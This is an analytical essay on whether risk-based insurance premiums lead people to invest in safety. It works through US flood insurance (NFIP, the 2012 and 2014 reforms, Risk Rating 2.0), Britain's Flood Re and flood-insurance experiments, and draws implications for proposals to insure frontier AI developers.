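# Does risk-based insurance pricing lead to safety investment? Evidence from flood insurance and its meaning for AI liability

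## The claim, and how US flood insurance sets its prices

Risk-based pricing means setting each customer's premium, the price of an insurance policy, according to the losses the insurer expects from that customer. Insurers do it mainly to cover their costs. Policymakers also value it because it is supposed to encourage spending on safety, usually called mitigation. If the premium follows the risk, customers can lower their premiums by lowering their risk. The owner of a house on a flood plain, for example, might raise it onto piers or cut openings in the foundation walls so that water can pass through. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), makes this argument for its own prices. FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0* (2025), a fact sheet on the current pricing method, describes premiums meant to "strongly signal those risks and promote actions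 to mitigate against them".

Suppose a house has a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage, so its expected loss is $2,000 a year. Raising the house cuts the chance to half a percent and the expected loss to $500. An insurer that prices by risk would then lower the premium by $1,500 a year, and the owner can weigh that saving against the cost of raising the house. If the insurer instead charges every house in town $1,200, the owner saves nothing on the premium. The reward for mitigation is the difference between the premium before and after the work, so an owner can pay a high premium and still get no reward if the work doesn't lower it.

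The claim matters for AI because several writers want to use insurance to make developers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the law require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to insure against catastrophic harm. It lists individually priced premiums among the tools insurers could use to limit risk. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.) *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). AI liability insurance is too new to have a history of price changes to study, but flood insurance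 has one because Congress and FEMA changed its prices by rule, on known dates, for some houses and not others.

### What people do when the premium rises

An owner whose premium rises may drop the policy instead of investing in mitigation. The house is then as likely to flood as before, and the loss falls on the owner, the mortgage lender or federal disaster aid. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, warned that more policyholders could drop their coverage if Congress failed to deal with affordability. Dropped policies reduce take-up, the share of those at risk who hold a policy. They also reduce the insurer's claims, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in safety.

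People may also leave the risky place, as when an owner sells or a developer builds on higher ground. A sale only changes who lives in the house, while total harm falls when the house is demolished or never built. Economists distinguish this response, a change in how much of a risky activity people do, from a change in how carefully they do it. Trout illustrates the distinction with driving, where the activity is the number of miles driven and care is the caution taken per mile. An AI developer could likewise test a model more thoroughly, go without insurance if the law allowed it, or decide not to build the model. Evidence about one of these responses is weak evidence about the others. If higher premiums reduce new building on a flood plain, safety improves, but that does not show whether anyone elevated an existing house.

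### Moral hazard, and whose loss the policy pays

Insurance by itself weakens an owner's motive to reduce risk. An uninsured owner of the house described above gains $1,500 a year, on average, from raising it. If an insurer pays for all flood damage at a flat premium, the owner gains nothing from raising it. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Risk-based pricing restores the motive by cutting the premium by $1,500 a year if the owner raises the house. Even perfect pricing therefore gives a well-informed insured owner only the same motive as an uninsured one. Insurance can make people safer than they would be without it only if something else already leads them to take too little care. Trout's paper is largely a catalogue of such distortions, including overconfidence and the expectation of a government bailout.

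Moral hazard can also affect where people build, because cheap insurance can draw new houses to land that would otherwise have stayed empty. *The Price of Risk* (Fabian 2024) studies this effect.

An NFIP policy partially covers the policyholder's own property. It pays at most $250,000 for a single-family house and $100,000 for its contents, and it does not pay for a hotel while the owner repairs the damage. Owners therefore still have some reason to avoid flood damage, whatever their premium.

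The AI proposals concern liability insurance, which pays for harm the policyholder causes to others. An uninsured party's motive to take care comes largely from the threat of a court judgment, which can take only what the party owns. A firm with $10 million in assets that could do $1 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $990 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the law required it to buy $500 million of cover at a premium based on its risk, it would pay each year for harm it could otherwise have ignored. Risk-based pricing might therefore change a judgment-proof company's behavior more than a homeowner's, so a weak response from homeowners would not by itself refute the case for AI insurance. However, the company's insurer has to estimate both the chance of harm and the chance that a court will hold the company liable, while a flood insurer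 has to estimate only the chance and cost of a flood.

### The programme Congress founded in 1968

*Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that standard American homeowners' policies exclude flood damage and that the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) writes most flood policies. Most private insurers stopped selling flood cover after the Mississippi floods of 1927, as Fabian recounts, and for four decades flood victims relied on federal disaster aid. The National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 was meant to replace some of that aid with insurance funded by premiums.

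Congress gave the programme two purposes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) summarises as providing access to flood insurance and reducing the nation's flood risk. These purposes conflict because affordable cover makes it cheaper to live on a flood plain, but many existing residents cannot pay a price high enough to discourage building there. Cackley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Flood Risk Mitigation* that FEMA had borrowed about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005, largely because an emphasis on affordability had left premiums too low to pay for major floods.

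The programme has always used building standards as well as prices. Towns and counties join voluntarily and must enforce minimum standards in return for access to the insurance. Most importantly, the lowest floor of a new house in the high-risk zone must be at or above the base flood elevation, the height that water reaches in a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. FEMA draws the zones on flood maps. The high-risk zone (officially the Special Flood Hazard Area) is land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, or about 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage.

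The maps also determine who must buy flood insurance. Federally regulated lenders, and agencies that back or buy mortgages, must require it on any house in the high-risk zone. Owners without a mortgage can choose not to insure, and many owners with one go uninsured despite the requirement. The Congressional Research Service cites a New York City study in which 61 percent of mortgaged properties subject to the requirement were insured in 2012 and 73 percent in 2016, compared with 37 percent of high-risk properties without a mortgage. In October 2026, GAO recommended that Congress extend the requirement to more at-risk homes (Walton 2026, *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*).

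Many houses already stood on flood plains when FEMA first mapped those areas. Congress gave their owners a discount, the pre-map subsidy, which covers houses built before the end of 1974 or before the community's first flood map, whichever came later. The subsidy's designers expected it to be temporary because they thought floods would eventually destroy the worst-placed houses. About 15 percent of policies still had the discount in October 2023.

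### The reforms of 2012 and 2014

Owners without the subsidy paid what FEMA called a full-risk premium, which was meant to cover expected losses and costs but reflected risk only crudely. Horn (2022), in *National Flood Insurance Program*, explains that from the 1970s until 2021 FEMA grouped houses by flood zone, building type and height relative to the base flood elevation, and charged each group a single rate nationwide. In Fabian's example, the owner of a single-family house with no basement and $200,000 of cover would pay the same in Rhode Island as in Florida, and the same 10 feet from the coastline as 100 feet from it. FEMA used height only to set the full-risk rates, not the subsidised ones.

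The Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of July 2012 was meant to raise subsidised premiums to the full-risk level, faster for some owners than for others. It also abolished grandfathering, which let owners keep the rate for their old zone after a new map moved their house into a riskier one. In 2014 Congress reversed much of this with the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act. That Act restored grandfathering, restored the subsidy for people who had bought or newly insured a pre-map house since July 2012, and created a further discount for houses that a new map placed in the high-risk zone. The percentages below are yearly rises on the existing premium for pre-map houses, so a yearly rise of 25 percent does not end a subsidy in four years.

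| Policyholder | Under the 2012 Act | Under the 2014 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main home, owned and insured since before July 2012 | Full-risk premium phased in over five years after a new flood map | 5 to 15 percent |
| Main home bought after 6 July 2012, or uninsured on that date | Full-risk premium at once | Subsidy restored, then 5 to 15 percent |
| Second home or business | 25 percent | 25 percent |
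| Owner who chose to let the policy lapse | Full-risk premium at once | The same, unless the owner no longer had a duty to insure |
| Owner who refused federal help with mitigation | Full-risk premium at once | Full-risk premium at once |

The 15 percent ceiling applies to the average rise across a class of houses. The premium on a single main home can rise by up to 18 percent a year, and this cap still applies to most main homes.

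The Acts' penalties for lapsing and for refusing help directly targeted two of the responses described earlier, apart from any effect of price. Biggert-Waters also required more lenders to collect flood premiums along with the mortgage payment, a rule that took effect in January 2016 and makes a policy harder to drop. The 2014 Act added a flat yearly surcharge of $25 on main homes and $250 on other properties, which mitigation does not reduce. Neither Act changed how FEMA estimated a house's risk, and both kept the mortgage duty.

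### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA changed the estimate with Risk Rating 2.0, which prices each house separately. The method uses the distance to water, the type of water, the height of the ground and of the lowest floor, the kind of foundation and the cost of rebuilding. It also counts flooding from heavy rain, which the old rates left out. It draws on three commercial catastrophe models, which are programs that simulate thousands of possible floods and the damage each would do. Horn lists three kinds of work that earn a credit: installing flood openings, raising the house onto posts, piles or piers, and moving machinery above the lowest floor. Previously, FEMA gave credit only for raising a building and, in some circumstances, for flood-proofing it.

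New policies moved to the method on 1 October 2021 and existing ones at their first renewal after 1 April 2022, according to FEMA's *Understanding Risk Rating 2.0* (2025). Cackley's testimony dates the change to April 2023, by which time every yearly policy would have renewed. Premium decreases applied at the first renewal, but increases for existing policyholders remain subject to the limits Congress set, so premiums can take years to reach the new price. GAO found that 9 percent of policies needed increases of more than 300 percent, which would more than quadruple the premium. At 18 percent a year, that takes at least nine annual increases. A seller can pass the current discount on to the buyer, which Biggert-Waters had forbidden.

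The reform left flood-zone boundaries, building standards, access to the insurance and the mortgage duty unchanged. Fabian points out that this is a great advantage for researchers, because earlier changes often altered price, access and rules together. The reform's weakness as a test of the claim is that owners may not understand the price. Agents used to work out a premium from printed tables, but now they type an address into a system that returns a figure. FEMA took until the autumn of 2024 to finish two online tools that let owners see how flood openings or raised machinery would change their premiums.

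Congress keeps the programme running through short extensions. It renewed the programme in September 2026, before its authority expired at the end of that month, but only until 11 December (NAHB, *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Hemenway counted 36 such extensions since fiscal year 2017 (*National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, 2026). On 7 December Congress had yet to pass another (Simpson, *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week*, 2026). During a lapse FEMA cannot sell new policies, though existing ones run until they expire. The programme lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and for two days in February 2026, so a fall in policy numbers around those dates may have nothing to do with price.

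### How researchers isolate the effect of a price

Most studies of these reforms use a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose a reform raises premiums on a county's second homes but not on its main homes. The share of second homes on raised foundations is 4 percent before the reform and 9 percent three years later. Some of that 5-point rise might have happened without the reform, because a recent storm or a new grant could also have persuaded owners to build higher. Over the same years, the share among main homes rises from 3 to 6 percent. The estimated effect of the reform is the difference between the two changes, 5 minus 3, or 2 percentage points.

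The answer is reliable only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. This helps, but it cannot rule out a later event that affects one group more, such as a hurricane hitting the beachfront, where second homes cluster. Fabian applies the design to new construction in Florida and North Carolina from 2016 to 2023. Fabian calculates the premium for a hypothetical house on each plot under the old and new methods, then compares areas where the premium changed a lot with areas where it barely changed.

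The reforms are not equally suited to this treatment. Starting on 6 July 2012, Biggert-Waters distinguished pre-map houses that changed owners from those that did not, but Congress ended that distinction within two years, which left little time to plan and pay for raising a house. Risk Rating 2.0 has lasted longer and changed prices by widely varying amounts. But people buying a new policy pay the full new price immediately, while existing policyholders whose premiums must rise pay the increase in yearly steps.

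## When a premium rewards protection, and what subsidies take away

Insurance can replace spending on safety or encourage it. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) explained why by distinguishing two ways to reduce a risk. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, as when an owner moves the furnace out of the basement. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as when an owner builds a wall that keeps out most floods.

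Self-insurance and ordinary insurance are substitutes because both leave the owner with more money after a flood. If ordinary insurance becomes more expensive, owners buy less of it and self-insure more. Self-protection can also lower the price of insurance. At a fair price, cover against a 2 percent risk costs 2 cents per dollar of cover. An owner who halves the risk halves that price, and the saving grows with the amount of cover. Insurance and self-protection can therefore be complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile, but only if the insurer learns about the protection and charges less because of it.

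Compared with having no insurance, a well-priced policy may give a cautious owner more reason to invest in protection, but it gives no more reason to a risk-neutral owner, who cares only about average costs. An uninsured owner who builds a flood wall and is flooded anyway can end up worse off than if they had never built it, and that prospect can put a cautious owner off building. Full cover at a fair price removes this danger, so the owner need only compare the cost of the wall with the saving on the premium.

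Under this theory, if the flood reforms raise premiums by the same amount whatever owners do to their houses, owners who drop their policies may take more care because they now bear their own losses. Those who stay insured have no new reason to protect their houses.

### Parties that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Ehrlich and Becker studied people protecting themselves, while Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might harm others and be unable to pay for all the harm. Such judgment-proof parties, such as a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Shavell's example of taking on too much risky activity is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

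The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, and in Shavell's model care falls as assets fall until the poorest injurers take none. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. It has a stronger motive to take that care because doing so removes its liability entirely, while under strict liability the same care only makes an accident less likely. Some injurers therefore take the required care under a negligence rule even though they could not pay for the whole harm.

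Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Suppose the person with $30,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing the $100,000 harm. Full cover at a fair price costs $10,000, of which $7,000 pays for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Going without insurance costs the person only $3,000 on average. A risk-neutral person in this position never buys cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if their assets are large enough. The injurers whose assets fall furthest short of the harm they might cause are therefore the least likely to insure, which is an argument for making insurance compulsory.

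Shavell did not expect insurance to improve care in every case. An insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device and charge less if it has. Judging how well a power company trains the operators of its nuclear plant may be much harder. If the insurer can't tell, the company saves nothing on its premium by training them better, and the insurance reduces its motive to do so.

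### What compulsory insurance changes

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person pays a premium of $5,000, closer to the expected harm of $10,000. The higher cost may discourage people from activities that do more harm than good.

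Suppose the person can reduce the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Without insurance, this is worth $100, a tenth of a percent of the person's assets. With $500,000 of cover, the same reduction lowers the premium by $500 if the insurer can observe it. In that case, compulsory insurance increases care much more than liability alone would.

If the insurer cannot observe how much care injurers take, compulsory insurance usually reduces that care. One reason is ordinary moral hazard, and the other is that the premium reduces the assets the injurer has at stake. Someone with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 left to lose. Shavell finds that in this situation the law may do better to require a minimum level of assets, which keeps the poorest injurers out of the activity without weakening the others' incentive to take care.

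Either rule can also exclude people who ought to take part. Someone might gain more than $10,000 from the activity, enough to justify its expected harm, and still be unable to afford the premium for full cover. The best required amount may therefore be less than the full harm. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one assumption so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. They found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity altogether could then be best. Shavell modelled individuals, though he expected many of his conclusions to apply to firms.

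Trout lists the tools insurers have besides price: deductibles, inspections, safety conditions in the policy, refusal of cover and research into safer technology. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm overall when all these efforts, including pricing, outweigh the moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit (the most the insurer will pay). An insurer whose premiums poorly reflect how careful its customers are might still make them more careful by inspecting them.

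### A formula for the reward

The comparisons below use a simple formula for how much a safety measure is worth to the party that pays for it. The formula is only a bookkeeping aid made for these comparisons, and it does not come from Shavell or from Ehrlich and Becker.

Yearly reward = D × [c(1 − s)a + (1 − c)b]

- D is the expected loss that the measure prevents each year.
- c is the share of that loss that insurance covers.
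- s is the share of the premium that a subsidy pays.
- a is the share of the improvement that the price recognises. It is 1 if the unsubsidised premium falls by the full amount of the insured loss prevented, and 0 if the premium does not change.
- b is the share of the uninsured loss that the party itself bears. Victims, lenders or taxpayers bear the rest.

The first term in the brackets is the saving on the premium, and the second is the uninsured loss that the party avoids. The formula assumes that the buyer is risk-neutral and that the insurer sets a new price every year and has no costs except claims.

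In Shavell's example, D is $1,000, because the measure prevents expected harm equal to 0.1 percent of $1 million. The table applies the formula to three levels of cover. With $500,000 of cover, the injurer has $95,000 left after paying the premium. That is 19 percent of the uninsured $500,000, so b is 0.19.

| Cover | Reward if the insurer prices care fully | Reward if the insurer cannot observe care |
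|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| $500,000 | $595 | $95 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $0 |

With full cover, c is 1 and the reward is D(1 − s)a, compared with D × b without insurance. Full cover therefore increases the reward only if (1 − s)a is greater than b. The injurer in the example can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so an insurer that recognises more than a tenth of each improvement increases the motive for care. A homeowner who would bear the whole cost of a flood has a b of 1, so no accurately priced policy can increase the reward. If disaster aid would pay 30 percent of the owner's loss, b falls to 0.7, and insurance increases the reward if more than 70 percent of the improvement reaches the owner through the premium.

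The same pricing error therefore matters more in some markets than in others. If an insurer cut premiums by only half of the reduction in expected losses from each safety improvement, insurance would make a well-off homeowner less careful but a judgment-proof company (one that can't pay the damages it owes) more careful.

### Subsidies that flatten the price, and subsidies that do not

A subsidy reduces the reward for mitigation only if the government pays less after the owner mitigates. In the earlier example, the owner could cut the house's expected loss from $2,000 a year to $500 by raising it. For simplicity, the example assumes that insurance covers the whole loss. Under each of the three kinds of help in the table, the owner pays $800 before raising the house.

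| Help from the government | Owner's cost before raising the house | Owner's cost afterwards | Yearly reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 60 percent off the premium | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| A flat premium of $800 | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| A fixed payment of $1,200 | $800 | A gain of $700 | $1,500 |

The percentage discount sets s to 0.6, so the owner keeps 40 percent of the saving. The flat premium sets a to zero. The fixed payment does not reduce the reward, because the owner receives $1,200 whatever happens to the premium.

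The old pre-map subsidy was close to a flat premium, because the subsidised rate ignored a house's height. GAO explains that FEMA generally did not ask for a survey of that height. As long as a house stayed on the subsidised rate, raising the house saved the owner almost nothing in premiums, and a higher rate that still ignored height would not have changed this.

The average size of a subsidy is therefore a poor guide to its effect on care. *Sheltering from Climate Risks* (Rickard, 2024) cites an estimate that NFIP premiums in high-risk areas were about two-thirds of the expected value of the insurance. If every owner paid two-thirds of an accurate price, owners would get two-thirds of the full reward for protecting their property. If FEMA reached the same average by charging some owners a flat rate, those owners would get none of that reward.

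GAO wants Congress to replace discounted premiums with aid based on income. Every household's premium would start from the full-risk price. GAO estimates that the aid would cost between $585 million and $2.0 billion in its first year, compared with about $3.9 billion for the discounts. But neither of the two designs it costed provides a fixed payment, and under both, households that receive aid would lose much of the reward for protecting their homes.

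In one design, the government pays whatever part of the premium exceeds a set share of income. With the share at 1 percent, a household with an income of $40,000 and a $900 premium pays $400. If mitigation cut the premium to $600, the household would still pay $400 and the government would keep the $300 saving. In the other design, the government pays 80 percent of the premium for a household with half the median income of its area. If $40,000 is half the local median, the same household would pay $180 before mitigation and $120 after it, a saving of $60.

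Other designs could support mitigation directly. GAO mentions making mitigation a condition of aid. Horn (2023), in *Options for Making the National Flood Insurance Program More Affordable*, suggests linking aid to loans or grants for mitigation, and the economists Carolyn Kousky and Howard Kunreuther have proposed a similar combination of vouchers and loans. With a loan or grant, the household doesn't have to pay the full cost of the work before it saves anything.

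Community discounts also reduce the reward for protecting a house. FEMA takes 5 to 45 percent off premiums in communities that exceed its minimum standards. In the unincorporated parts of Los Angeles County the discount is 20 percent, according to Los Angeles County Public Works' *What IS Changing Under Risk Rating 2.0*. Owners get it whether or not they have protected their own houses, and because it applies to every premium, it also cuts the saving from mitigation by 20 percent. The discount may still encourage local governments to act, but GAO found that FEMA had not checked whether some of the activities it rewards reduce losses.

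### How the annual cap delays the reward

About two-thirds of policies still had a discount in December 2022, when the median premium was $689 and the median full-risk premium under Risk Rating 2.0 was $1,288. The owner of a house with those two prices would pay $689 at first, and the premium could rise by up to 18 percent a year toward $1,288. Horn reports a FEMA estimate that raising a house to one foot above the base flood elevation could cut its premium by 30 percent, which would reduce this house's full-risk price to about $902.

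| Renewal after the work | Premium without the work | Premium with the work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $813 | $813 | $0 |
| Second | $959 | $902 | $57 |
| Third | $1,132 | $902 | $230 |
| Fourth and later | $1,288 | $902 | $386 |

The owner saves nothing in the first year because the premium rises at the maximum rate with or without mitigation. Over the first five renewals, the owner saves about $1,060, compared with about $1,930 if there were no cap. These figures ignore inflation and changes in the estimated risk. They also slightly overstate the savings because GAO's medians include flat charges that mitigation does not reduce.

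Owners wait longest for savings from small improvements. A measure that took 5 percent off the full-risk price of this house would save nothing until the fourth renewal, while one that took off more than 37 percent would save something at the first. Owners of the most underpriced houses also wait longer. If the premium had to quadruple, from $689 to $2,756, a 30 percent cut in the full-risk price would save nothing until the seventh renewal. The 9 percent of policies that need increases at least that large presumably cover many of the houses where mitigation would prevent the most damage.

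Sources differ slightly on how FEMA treats mitigation under the cap. Cackley told Congress that mitigation reduces current premiums for people who already pay the full-risk price and reduces future increases for people with discounts, which matches the table. According to the Los Angeles County page, mitigation discounts will apply to existing policyholders once they reach the full-risk rate. Taken literally, that could delay the first saving to the fourth year in this example. Either way, most existing policyholders would get no immediate reward for a modest improvement.

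A patient owner would still count the later savings, so the cap does not remove the motive entirely. But the owner needs to know the future full-risk price, trust Congress to let the premium reach it, and expect to own the house long enough to benefit. An owner who plans to sell has to hope that buyers will pay more for a house whose premium will rise less.

GAO projected that 95 percent of policies would reach full-risk premiums by 2037. By the time virtually all do, the discounts will have cost the programme about $27 billion in premiums. A 25 percent cap for every policy would cut the transition from 15 years to 11 and the shortfall to $18 billion. A 9 percent cap, which some members of Congress have proposed, would extend the transition to 34 years and raise the shortfall to $69 billion. GAO assumed that everyone would renew. If 6 percent of discounted policyholders left each year, the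 shortfall would fall to $19 billion, but part of that saving would come from more people going uninsured.

### The cost of raising a house

Even an accurate premium may be too small for savings on it to cover the cost of the work. Cackley cites figures from 2008 to 2014 showing that elevations with FEMA funding cost the federal government an average of $107,000 per house. That is about 83 years of the median full-risk premium. If raising the house saved the owner $386 a year, recovering that amount would take about 277 years. The true cost is probably higher, because states, towns or owners typically pay another quarter of the project's cost and prices have risen since 2014. In two examples from Rickard, both registered in 2022, raising 24 homes in Houston cost about $154,000 each, and raising two homes in Berkeley, New Jersey, cost about $259,000 each.

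Raising a house makes more financial sense when its premium is much higher, but the savings are often still too small to justify the cost. Horn reports an average premium of $5,878 in early 2021 for policies whose premiums must rise by 25 percent a year, a group that includes second homes, businesses and houses with severe repeated losses. Halving that premium would save $2,939 a year, so recovering the $107,000 cost of raising the house would take about 36 years, without counting interest. A 30-year loan for that amount at 5 percent would cost about $6,960 a year, which is more than the whole premium. If raising a house halves its premium, the savings cover the loan payments only when the original premium is at least about $14,000 a year.

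This comparison leaves out the second part of the formula. Raising a house also spares its owner uninsured losses, such as hotel bills and damage above the policy limit, and spares everyone the disruption of a flood. Some owners would find the work worthwhile for those reasons, with the premium saving covering part of the cost. But flood premiums alone would not be enough to get most existing houses raised, even if FEMA set every price perfectly.

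Raising a house makes more financial sense when the owner is building or rebuilding anyway, because the extra height then adds less to the cost. Cheaper measures can also be worthwhile. Costs and discounts vary with the building, but as an illustration, suppose an owner could install flood openings for $1,500 and get 5 percent off the full-risk premium. The work would pay for itself in about 23 years at the median premium of $1,288, but in about five years at $5,878.

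Some measures that look cheap don't earn a discount. FEMA gives its machinery discount only if the owner raises all the covered equipment to at least the level of the floor above the first floor. An owner who lifts a water heater onto a platform may avoid some damage but get no discount.

Many households also lack the money to protect their homes. In Rickard's model of high-risk areas, households near their borrowing limits prefer subsidised insurance to raising their homes, because they can stop paying for insurance if their income falls but cannot easily recover money spent on a higher foundation. Richer households raise their homes or sell the risky ones, and poorer households end up owning more of the housing that is most likely to flood. Rickard concludes that insurance subsidies can increase total flood damage, and suggests that governments spend the savings from lower subsidies on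 grants or loans for mitigation.

The model probably makes mitigation look too easy. When perceived flood risk rises, insurance in the model grows about six times as much as home elevation, but in Rickard's data on NFIP policies it grew about fourteen times as much. Something besides income and borrowing limits may be stopping owners from raising their homes.

### Whether the discounts match the losses prevented

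A discount rewards a protective measure correctly only if it is close to the loss the measure prevents. The evidence on whether discounts meet this test is inconsistent. Rickard cites one study in which elevating a high-risk house insured for the maximum amount cut its premium to just under half, and another in which elevated homes had claims only 16 percent lower than other homes. If both figures described the same houses, the premium would fall about three times as much as the claims, and FEMA's discount for elevation would be too large.

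The premium study and the claims study probably describe different houses. The premium study compares prices for the same house with and without elevation. The claims study compares real houses, and owners are more likely to build high where floods are frequent and deep, which would make elevation look less effective than it is. Horn reports a much larger effect from internal FEMA studies, which found 65 percent less flood damage in buildings that met the programme's standards. That figure may overstate the effect of elevation, because buildings that meet the standards tend to be newer and differ in more than their height. The true reduction could lie anywhere between these numbers, and it must vary with the height of the house and the depth of local floods.

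The current discounts at least increase with height. The Louisiana State University AgCenter guide *What is Risk Rating 2.0?* lists a 22.1 percent discount for a building on a crawlspace if its first floor is three feet above the ground rather than at ground level. That saves about $285 a year on the median full-risk premium.

A percentage discount can overpay for mitigation even when it matches the percentage reduction in expected claims, because premiums also cover insurers' costs. About 30 percent of a typical NFIP premium goes to the private companies that sell and service the policies, which leaves about $900 of a $1,288 premium for claims and everything else. If a measure prevents 30 percent of the claims and FEMA takes 30 percent off the whole premium, the owner saves $386 while expected claims fall by at most $270. In the formula, a would then be above 1.

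FEMA also raises the price after repeated claims. Cackley describes a house in South Carolina with a premium of $1,507 and one flood claim since April 2023. A second claim would add $482 to the yearly premium, and a third would raise the surcharge to $964. This gives owners another reason to prevent flood damage. Repeated claims matter to the programme because properties with two or more losses had received 48 percent of all claim payments by December 2021.

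The surcharge also gives owners a reason not to report damage. FEMA counts claims over a rolling period of 20 years, and if an annual surcharge of $482 lasted that long, it would cost the owner $9,640. An owner with $5,000 of damage from a second flood might save money by paying for the repairs instead of filing a claim. The programme's claims would then fall without any change in how often the house floods.

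### Britain's Flood Re

Britain subsidises flood insurance differently. Most British home insurance covers flood damage, and since 2016 insurers have been able to pass the flood part of a policy to Flood Re, a fund supported by a levy on home insurers. Flood Re charges the insurer according to the home's tax band, a rough measure of its value, and not its flood risk. If an owner fits flood doors, the insurer still pays Flood Re the same amount, so it has little reason to charge the owner less. In the formula, a is close to zero, as it was for America's pre-map houses.

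Flood Re excludes homes built since the start of 2009, so the subsidy should not encourage developers to build on flood plains. Since 2022, participating insurers have also been able to pay up to £10,000 on top of the repair bill to make a house more resistant to future floods, but only after it has flooded.

A 2024 study by Garbarino, Guin and Lee, which Rickard cites, found that the subsidy from Britain's Flood Re scheme also raised the prices and sales of high-risk homes, more than offsetting the effect of their higher flood risk. Part of the benefit therefore goes to people who sell risky homes. If buyers no longer demand a discount for flood risk, an owner who reduces that risk may also recover little of the cost when selling. Flood Re is due to close in 2039, when British insurers are supposed to return to pricing each home according to its risk.

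## Laboratory experiments and household surveys

Researchers who study real flood policies cannot see what an owner would have done under different terms. Comparing insured owners with uninsured ones can mislead, because cautious owners may be more likely to insure. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who has insurance and who gets a discount for protection, and keep everything else the same.

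### A flood insurance game

*Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports such an experiment, run at the University of Amsterdam with 357 participants, most of them students. Each participant started with a virtual house and 75,000 points in savings, and a flood could do 50,000 points of damage to the house. In each of 12 rounds, participants could buy protection that reduced the damage from any later flood but not the chance of a flood. They then paid their premium and learned whether their house had flooded.

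Each participant played six of these games. One group played without insurance. Everyone else had to insure, so they could not respond to the premium by dropping the policy. In the insured games, the chance of a flood was 3 or 15 percent per round, and the deductible, the share of the damage that the policyholder pays, was 5, 15 or 20 percent. Some insured participants paid a premium that did not depend on their protection. Others received a discount based on the damage their protection was expected to prevent, a loan at 1 percent interest that spread the cost of protection over ten rounds, or both. The table gives the average number of points that insured participants spent on protection in the first round.

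| Chance of flood | Deductible | No discount or loan | Discount | Loan | Discount and loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 1,793 | 3,550 | 1,633 | 2,088 |
| 3% | 15% | 2,405 | 3,283 | 1,750 | 3,421 |
| 3% | 20% | 2,727 | 3,850 | 1,883 | 3,719 |
| 15% | 5% | 3,471 | 8,967 | 3,500 | 7,772 |
| 15% | 15% | 4,050 | 8,417 | 3,050 | 7,807 |
| 15% | 20% | 5,421 | 9,233 | 3,817 | 8,614 |

The discount increased spending by 37 to 98 percent when the chance of a flood was 3 percent, and by 70 to 158 percent when it was 15 percent. The statistical evidence is weakest for the smallest increase.

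Participants without insurance spent an average of 7,288 points when the chance of a flood was 15 percent. Insured participants without a discount or loan spent much less, as the theory of moral hazard predicts. When the chance was 3 percent, uninsured participants spent 2,712 points, and insured participants spent noticeably less only if their deductible was 5 percent. The 3 percent games are closer to what most homeowners on a flood plain face, so moral hazard may be a smaller problem for them than theory suggests.

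At the higher risk, participants with a discount spent more on protection than those with no insurance. Individual choices varied so much that this difference could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that the discount arrived every round, while uninsured participants benefited from protection only if a flood came. On average, protection was worth about as much to both groups. Participants with a discount also reported less regret about buying protection when no flood followed.

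Raising the deductible from 5 to 20 percent increased spending by a little over half at both levels of risk. Mol and colleagues considered this effect modest and expected discounts to work better. Spending also rose with the chance of a flood, but less than proportionately. Uninsured participants who faced five times the risk spent only 2.7 times as much.

The loan had no significant effect, with or without the discount. This is weak evidence against real loans for mitigation, because participants in the game repaid the loan within minutes and had plenty of savings, unlike the poorer households in Rickard's model.

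### The same game with homeowners

Students have little experience of owning or insuring a house, so Mol, Botzen and Blasch ran a simpler version online with 2,111 homeowners (average age 54) on Dutch flood plains (*Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes*, 2020). The chance of a flood was 1 percent a year, the deductible was 5 percent, and each owner made a single decision about protection for the next 25 years.

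Owners with compulsory insurance spent an average of 4,743 points without a discount and 5,858 with one, an increase of 23 percent. When insurance was voluntary, owners who bought it spent an average of 4,478 points without a discount and 6,321 with one, an increase of 41 percent. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The 41 percent figure is also slightly less reliable, because the researchers assigned the discount at random but owners then chose whether to insure.

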